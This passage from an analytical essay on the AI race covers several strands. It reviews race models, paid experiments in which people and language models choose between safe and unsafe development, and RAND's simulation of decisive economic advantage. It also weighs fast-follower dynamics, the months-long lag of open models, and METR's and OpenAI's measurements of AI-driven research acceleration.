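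In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Unlike Gan's model, this one includes both income along the way and a reward for finishing first. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, so the countries can expect nine rounds of income before it does. Suppose also that a country that accelerates earns 1 more per round than at the normal pace, because it has better products to sell. If second place is worth 60, a country that accelerates loses 2 at the end but gains 9 along the way, so it will accelerate for the income alone.

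Conversely, if cheap open models wiped out the extra income but second place was still worth only 20, the country would accelerate to come first. In this example, the country might hold back only if both prizes shrink. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why evidence that one prize matters cannot show that the other doesn't.

The RAND report mentions that a fast follower could do better than the leader, a possibility its model leaves out. In that case, no country would want to accelerate to come first, although somebody would still have to develop the technology for the others to copy. The report also acknowledges that it combines the rewards from developing AGI with those from spreading it through the economy. A country could aim for the rewards from spreading AGI and let others compete for those from developing it.

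In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn assume that there is a prize for reaching AGI first and study how competing for it affects safety. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of winning, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows them down. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

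Past a critical market size, firms in this model race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. A firm that drops out is still exposed to a disaster caused by someone else, so it may prefer to take its chance of winning. This limits what can be inferred from how hard companies race, since a company might spend enormous sums on being first and still wish the race had never begun. Cheap open models wouldn't change that unless they affected what the company would gain by beating its rivals.

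### People playing the race for money

All of these models assume that players work out what is best for them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recorded what people did when paid to play a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

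The players also earned units in each round. If both played safe, they got 1 unit each, and if both played unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Players who had developed unsafely and then won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. A player who had always been unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback, and one who had been unsafe half the time faced half of it. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups, and 340 people completed the experiment.

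After the first round, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 56% when it was 60%, and 56% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers had also expected attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict who would play unsafely, but they found no such relationship.

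The size of the prize may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always safe tie and get 59 units each. A player who is unsafe just once against a safe opponent wins by half a step. That player faces only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 units. In this game, unlike Gan's, a tiny lead wins the whole prize, so players are strongly tempted to take at least a small risk.

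Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly twice as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players' first moves also gave some indication of their later behavior.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is much less secure. It comes from an analysis that let the effect of a player's position depend on what both players had just done. When both had been safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to be unsafe in the next round, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first moves. When the player had been unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. In a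 simpler analysis that treated all situations alike, players who were ahead were, if anything, a little more likely to be unsafe. Position may well affect how safely people play, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

The prize was 100 units in every group, so the results cannot show whether people would race less for a smaller one. They also cannot separate the wish to win from the wish to earn more along the way, since an unsafe move earned 1.4 units more than a safe one whatever the opponent did. Players got ahead or fell behind through their own choices rather than by assignment, so those who were ahead had often got there by making unsafe moves.

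Fernández Domingos and Han cite several earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner. A test of the effect of open models could use the same race but give the loser 60 units, as if the loser could download most of the winner's technology. If tied players got 80 each, a single unsafe move against a safe opponent would be worth about 14 units more than staying safe in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, compared with 44 in the original game.

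### Language models playing the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to AI systems, again with a prize of 100 units. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano was unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. People were unsafe 56% of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models were unsafe between 73% and 83% of the time.

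The models also reacted differently to risk. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose unsafe development at each maximum risk.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
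| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Fernández Domingos and Han built a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread through a population. At its main setting, the model predicts that players will be unsafe about 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% of the time when it is 60%, and 2% of the time when it is 90%. People's behaviour changed much less sharply. Claude Opus 5 was closer to the prediction, almost always playing unsafe at 10% and almost never at 90%. To fit the human results, the researchers had to assume that people experimented a lot and were barely influenced by which strategies did best. Race models with perfectly calculating players may therefore exaggerate how sharply real competitors would respond to a change in incentives.

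The AI results are a poor guide to how companies behave because small changes in the instructions had large effects. When Pham and colleagues told models that the executive they were playing was very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, the rate of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference.

It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model not among those above. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models would probably do better.

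Two of the OpenAI models also played in groups of three, four and five, which might have tested Gan's prediction that developers race harder when there are more of them. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with group size, but the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

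## Simulations and arguments about whether a lead of months lasts

The race models discussed so far include a value for finishing first but no account of where that value comes from. If rivals can download an equivalent system a few months after the winner builds it, the strategic prize consists only of what the winner can do in those months and any advantage that lasts beyond them. Some writers think a lead of a few months could decide the race, while others expect the losers to catch up.

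### From months to capability

The best-known case for the value of a short lead is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicts that superintelligence will bring a "decisive economic and military advantage". Automated researchers would build better ones, and the resulting systems would then work on weapons and the rest of science. According to AI Law Wiki's summary of the essay, he thinks this could compress a century of discoveries into a decade, and that even a few months' lead could be overwhelming. In an essay the same year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority and then share its benefits with countries that support them. Mateusz credits these two essays with doing most to spread the idea, but complains that its advocates mostly advise getting there first and say little about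 how to use the lead, though Amodei is a partial exception.

The argument depends on each month of a lead mattering more as progress speeds up. One measure of progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that this length doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its follower can. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would let it handle tasks 64 times as long.

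In practice, progress would speed up gradually. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) reuses the 18-month scenario from the earlier race model and measures capability on an index from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, when AI surpasses human scientists. A leader at full speed takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and another three to reach 1. The table shows the capability gap, calculated with Gan's equation, between this leader and a follower that stays three or six months behind.

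| Month | Leader's capability | Gap with a six-month lag | Gap with a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

When the leader surpasses human scientists, a follower six months behind is less than a third of the way there. Halving the lag halves the initial gap but reduces the final gap by only about a quarter. These figures illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it, because Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive between 0 and 1 on the index.

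### RAND's simulation of two economies

A large gap in capability could still close later. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, examines when it would keep growing instead. Sytsma simulates a leading and a following economy in a world with AGI and tracks four gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how good each side's AI systems are.
- **Deployment:** how much of the economy's work they do.
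- **Hardware:** the chips, data centres and energy available to run them.
- **Capital:** all other productive assets, such as buildings and machinery.

Better technology encourages wider deployment, and experience from deployment improves the technology. Wider deployment also brings in more income, which pays for more hardware and allows still more deployment. The follower can narrow the gaps between itself and the leader by copying and investing. Sytsma calls the result a decisive economic advantage if the gaps reinforce each other so strongly that no policy available to the follower could restore the balance.

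In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantage has ended. The technology gap x and the deployment gap z then change at the rates

λ<sub>x</sub>x + βz and ρx + λ<sub>z</sub>z.

Here β is the effect of deployment on technology, and ρ is the effect of technology on deployment. The two λs describe how each gap would change by itself. If λ<sub>x</sub> is −0.14, for example, half the technology gap disappears in about five years. The economies converge if

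λ<sub>x</sub> + λ<sub>z</sub> < 0 and λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> > βρ.

The gaps in technology and deployment must tend to shrink on their own, and this tendency must be stronger than the feedback loop in which each gap widens the other.

A positive λ<sub>x</sub> represents recursive self-improvement, in which the leader pulls away faster the further ahead it is. But a lead can also grow without it. In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.2, so each gap would halve in three and a half years if nothing else affected it, while β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows because βρ, at 0.81, is larger than the product of the λs, 0.04.

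Scarce hardware can break this loop, because the leader can't deploy AI that it has no chips to run. It also makes a different loop important, in which the leader spends its higher income on hardware. If investment responds quickly, this second loop makes the lead grow when

βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ),

where μ is the effect of income on hardware and λ<sub>h</sub> describes how the hardware gap would change by itself. At the midpoints of Sytsma's ranges, leaving out self-improvement, the left side is 0.026 and the right side 0.028, so the lead just fails to grow. With unlimited hardware and the same values, the loop between technology and deployment would win easily, by 0.25 to 0.034. Hardware therefore does much of the work of preventing dominance in this model.

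Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges and followed each pair of economies for 20 years. The leader's initial advantage lasted between three months and two years before fading. Investment responded quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest. The speed of the response mostly affected how soon the income gap grew. The table averages the two halves.

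| Length of initial advantage | Gap closes | Gap grows, but to less than 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer initial lead made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. In this model, whether a lead grows or disappears depends on the strength of the feedbacks, not the lead's initial size. A lead of months can therefore become permanent if the feedbacks are strong enough. But in the runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

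Sytsma concludes that self-improving AI is sufficient for dominance but not necessary. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, meaning that AI improved itself. Reinvestment in hardware produced the gap in 80 of the others, and the loop between technology and deployment did so in two. The 96% share is partly due to the range chosen for λ<sub>x</sub>, −0.30 to 0.50, which gave about five-eighths of all runs self-improvement from the start. But roughly 78% of the runs with self-improvement reached a 100-fold gap within 20 years, compared with 5% of those without it.

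### When the follower intervenes

Sytsma reran the 100-fold cases with the follower acting once the leader was five times as rich. One package of policies restricted the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand its infrastructure. At its strongest, this package prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improvement but only 12% of the cases with self-improvement. A milder package, which limited the spread of the leader's AI to other countries, prevented the gap in at most 19% and 1% of these cases, respectively. Acting earlier helped, and the strongest restrictions then prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps in the cases with self-improvement.

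The policies did poorly against self-improvement partly because they were small. Even the strongest package lowered λ<sub>x</sub> by only 0.06, and λ<sub>x</sub> could be as high as 0.50. In the model, these measures also cost the follower nothing, although a country with a fifth of its rival's income might struggle to cut off the rival's chips.

An open-weight release would probably lower λ<sub>x</sub>, though Sytsma did not simulate one. The top of the range assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up is unavailable to the follower. If free models reduced that quarter to a twentieth, λ<sub>x</sub> would fall from about 0.5 to 0.1. The technology gap would still grow by itself, but it would take seven years to double instead of less than a year and a half.

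Copying may also be faster than Sytsma assumes. At the fastest rate in the simulation, the technology gap halves in 2.3 years. In Gan's model, copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month, which halves it in under seven months. Gan fitted that rate to the AI Futures Project's scenario, and technology probably spreads through an economy more slowly than model weights spread between laboratories. But if Sytsma's simulation does underestimate copying, it makes leads look longer-lasting than they are, although open weights do less to close the hardware gap.

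Some evidence suggests that developers currently catch up where they are behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studied 12 developers and found that when a developer trailed by 10 more points in a category of tasks, its next model tended to improve by 4.8 points more in that category. The effect came mainly from categories where the developer itself was weak, rather than ones where its best rival was unusually strong. Weak areas may be easier to improve, so this isn't clear evidence of copying.

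Several of the report's other assumptions affect how long a lead lasts. It assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human labour completely, and that the two economies do not trade with each other. Sytsma finds that a continuing need for some human workers would change when dominance occurs but would not necessarily prevent it. The report also assumes that the feedbacks stay equally strong however wide the gap becomes. If copying grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap might stop growing at some large size.

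The leader in the simulation also never starts behind in deployment or hardware, though a real leader in AI models might. Wang (2025), who writes about Chinese technology, notes in the annual essay *2025 letter* that China had more than two and a half times the electricity-generating capacity of the United States in 2024. If energy became the main constraint, reinvestment in hardware could favour the country with the second-best models.

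### The fast follower

The compounding argument depends on the leader keeping the benefits of its self-improvement loop to itself. Suppose OpenAI uses each generation of its model to build the next, then sells access to the eighth. A rival could use it to build a ninth without having paid to develop the sixth or seventh. Self-improvement would then help whoever made the best use of the latest release, and a fast follower could even take the lead more cheaply than the company it copied.

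Having the model is not enough to take the lead, though. In a simplified version of Gan's model, the leader gains ν points of capability a month, the follower gains a points from its own research, and copying closes a share δ of the gap. The gap eventually settles at

(ν − a)/δ.

A follower whose own research is slower than the leader's progress never overtakes the leader, however good it is at copying. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

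| Situation | Leader's monthly gain | Follower's own monthly gain | Share of gap copied each month | Eventual gap | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 3 | 1 | 10% | 20 points | 6.7 months |
| Only the leader automates research | 9 | 1 | 10% | 80 points | 8.9 months |
| Both automate | 9 | 3 | 10% | 60 points | 6.7 months |
| Both automate, and copying doubles | 9 | 3 | 20% | 30 points | 3.3 months |

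If the follower can use the leader's research tools, the time lag returns to its old length, but the capability gap is still three times as large as before. Faster copying then halves that gap. To take the lead, the follower would also need enough chips and skilled staff to do its own research faster than the leader. In Gan's full scenario, the follower's research runs at 13% of the leader's pace when the two have equal capability. Moonshot is short of compute, so it is unlikely to overtake the leader this way, even if it can stay close.

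A follower has better prospects if the leader pauses. In Gan's baseline, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a paused leader, since copying yields less as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even without copying.

The leader could also keep its eighth model for its own researchers, limit how much outsiders use it, or sell weaker models and finished products instead. If it released the eighth model only after building the tenth, rivals would always start two generations behind. The public lag would also understate the real one. If open models matched released models four months after release, but the leader had already used those models internally for three months, its rivals would be seven months behind.

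A company that withholds its best model loses sales, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos, and may need that money for chips. A government is less likely to mind losing sales. Secrecy fails if someone steals the weights. The fast-follower objection is therefore strongest when leaders must release each model soon after building it, each generation takes longer to build than to copy, and the follower has plenty of chips. It is much weaker against a well-funded project that can keep its models secret.

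### Limits from chips and experiments

Self-improvement may slow down before a lead becomes very large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. In the simplest version of their model, this requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to make further improvements arrive more than 1% faster. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, must increase research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual increase at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could easily be wrong. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers still lack clear frameworks for predicting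 where self-improvement would lead.

Experiments are one possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A thousand automated researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test those ideas. Some improvements also run out quickly. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that physical work such as making better chips can't speed up without limit.

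How much a lead grows also depends on how long each generation takes to build. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the boost that better AI gives to research with the growing difficulty of further progress. If the boost is twice as strong as that difficulty, an advantage can at most double in each development cycle, however much compute the laboratory has. Over half a year, a six-month lead could therefore double if each cycle takes six months, or grow up to 64-fold if each takes one month. The amplification may also stop as progress becomes harder.

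These bottlenecks make a lead of a few months less likely to become an enormous gap. But they help a fast follower less, because if chips for experiments are the scarce resource, the company with the most chips has an advantage that free weights don't remove.

Sharing models openly may also speed up the whole field while eliminating the leader's strategic advantage. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can form a self-amplifying system even if none could alone. Suppose a 10-point improvement at one laboratory produces another 7 points there in the next cycle and 4 at a rival that learns from it, and the rival's improvements spread in the same way. Without the rival, the first laboratory's gains would shrink from 10 to 7 to 4.9 points per cycle. With the rival, the combined gains rise from 10 to 11 to 12.1, while the difference between the two laboratories' gains falls from 10 to 3 to 0.9.

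### Using the lead in time

Even a very large advantage may matter little if rivals catch up before the leader can use it. Wang doubts that any country could gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, because Chinese laboratories follow American ones so closely. He argues that unless the advantage were "decisive immediately", the United States might fail to keep a monopoly on superintelligence, as it did with nuclear weapons. The United States held its nuclear monopoly for four years after Hiroshima, until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and didn't use it to take over the world.

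In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the value of being first depends on the conflict. The Second World War would surely have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered as much in the Cold War. A state fighting for survival might use a new weapon at once, while one competing for influence might hesitate until its rival had it too. An AI that could disable an enemy's military command in a day would be more dangerous than the early bomb in one respect, because the leading country would not need to spend years building an arsenal.

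In one of Gan's simulations, two countries agree to pause for 36 months, but the follower secretly continues and overtakes the leader after 12. The original leader resumes when the pause ends and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower would have been ahead for around two years, but this would matter only if it had used its lead during that time.

Mateusz warns that China could attack first if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. If no such advantage were possible, both countries could end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, but with more dangerous weapons.

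A follower has more time to respond when the route to dominance is economic. In Sytsma's simulation, the runs with self-improvement that reached a 100-fold income gap took about ten years on average to do so. A follower could easily download a model in that time, but perhaps could not build enough data centres and power stations to match the leader's.

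## Measurements of the open-model lag and of AI's speed-up of AI research

The simulations had to assume how far followers trail and how much AI speeds up research. In 2026 several groups tried to measure both. They measured the lag using models that anyone can buy or download, but measured the speed-up inside companies that keep their best models private, so the two sets of figures are hard to combine.

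### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates the lag from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The previous October, Epoch had estimated the lag at three months. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

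Individual models can lag by more than the average. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out five months earlier and scores 153.5, so on these figures K2.6 was at least five months behind. By the same reasoning, Kimi K2.5 was at least five and a half months behind GPT-5 when it came out in January. But the scores are uncertain (K2.6's interval runs from 148 to 159), and the rise in the average lag from three months to four may be noise.

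The choice of test matters at least as much. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and three sets of comparisons matched it with different closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own evaluations and looked for the closed model with the most similar results. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, did the same for cyberattacks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis and calculated the lag as the time from the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high to the open model's release date.

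| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| US tests, cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| UK tests, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| US tests, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| UK tests, long attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 7 months |

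In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did worse on long attacks than on narrow tasks. *The Task Frontier Race* would predict this, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. The 3.4-month lag makes the gap sound smaller than it was. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

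The latest estimates of the lag in particular skills are longer than Epoch's overall average. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. In September, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI had found a cyber lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier open models. Epoch's October estimate is at the top of that newer range, so it isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking.

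### What distorts the estimates

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, as Clark suspected Moonshot had done with K3. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private benchmarks may test harder or different skills, but the difference of about four months suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag.

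Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could similarly make open models look more capable than they are. A distilled model may do best on the kinds of question covered by those answers and worse on unfamiliar work. Distillation also makes today's lag a poor guide to a race in which the leaders stop selling their best models, because followers would then have nothing new to copy. The estimates don't separate what an open developer copied from what it could have achieved alone.

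The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can matter more than the lag. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of hacking tasks, in hours of expert work, that a model completes half the time. It places the Chinese open model GLM-5 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. The frontier's task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. But when GPT-5.3 Codex retried the tasks it had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens, its task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the same rate of doubling, that increase equals about ten months of progress, although some of it may come from getting a second try.

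Open models are often cheap enough to make a bigger budget practical. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models cost much less to run in AISI's tests than the older closed models they matched. A comparison at equal cost would therefore probably show a shorter lag, unless the open model wasted tokens, as K3 reportedly does.

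All these estimates leave out unreleased models, so Epoch AI inferred that the real lag might exceed four months, as Tech Jacks Solutions reports. Unreleased models also affect the apparent speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from one jump with Mythos, but that this steady trend disappears when its internal models are included.

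### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to those internal models' results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment except free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

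METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

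Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR also warned that the historical rate might have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's data make that less likely for the industry as a whole, since the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period.

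METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, where researchers told METR of only "signs of life".

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Suppose extra training compute and better algorithms each used to account for half of progress. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If chips and labour matter equally, and the number of chips doesn't change, finding improvements three times as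 fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra works with a range of four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up from internal models. That is encouragingly close to Cotra's figure, but hers depends on a very simple formula and theirs on self-reports.

Outsiders cannot check most of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic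 also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic said it redacted the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently thinks that knowing how it speeds up research is valuable to rivals, and they can't get that knowledge by downloading a model. This fits the arrival hypothesis, but a company that only wanted to protect its sales would keep the same secrets.

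### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The extra speed must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said privately that the speed-up might already exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*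 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings implied that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, but it makes the announcement weaker evidence that AI had already doubled the pace than METR's measurement is. The announcement is more useful as evidence of where Anthropic thinks its research is heading.

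### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has published more detail about what its AI agents do, but less about how much they speed up its models' improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that until June, agents in its research organization ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures the agents' running time, not how much useful work they did compared with staff.

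Spending rose just as quickly. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August. OpenAI's November figure was $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top users reached $23,000. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they had more chips, so agents do not explain the whole increase.

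Success rates come closer to measuring research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing code to serve models to users. Longer tasks still needed supervision. In the September figures, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

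These rates cover only the work that researchers chose to give to agents. A rising success rate understates the improvement if researchers delegate harder jobs as they come to trust the agents, and it exaggerates how much of research can be automated if they delegate only the jobs that agents do well. OpenAI used another AI system to judge the outcomes for its September success rates and left out unclear cases, some of which may have been failures. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures because the tasks that agents can't do become the bottleneck.

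### Do open models trail in research automation?

Open models probably lag in AI research by more than Epoch's average of four months. AI research involves long chains of work, and the cyber results suggest that open models are further behind on long tasks than on short ones. Most research problems are also new, so the lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks may be a better guide than results on public ones. A commenter under *How far behind are open models?* adds that a Kimi K2 model from November 2025 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 58 minutes when METR tested it. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. The test used METR's old method and a model several generations behind K3, so it is weak evidence of the lag now.

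An open model can still be useful in research without matching the leaders. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 when it drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Moonshot's use of K3 to optimize its own low-level code is one example of an open model contributing to AI research.

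OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of what a lag in research automation might mean. If success rates rose steadily between March and October, then in October the agents of a developer four months behind would complete about a third of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and those of a developer seven months behind would complete 23%. Either developer could get real help from its agents, but with much more human effort than OpenAI needed. These estimates assume that the same lag applies to research tasks and that the follower could afford to run as many agents, which Moonshot probably could not.

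The speed-up also means that each month of lag represents more progress. If the frontier had moved 1.4 times as fast since October 2025 (METR's figure when it includes every developer), Epoch's four-month lag would represent 5.6 months of progress at the old pace, compared with three months in its previous estimate. At Anthropic's estimated rate of 1.9, it would represent 7.6 months.

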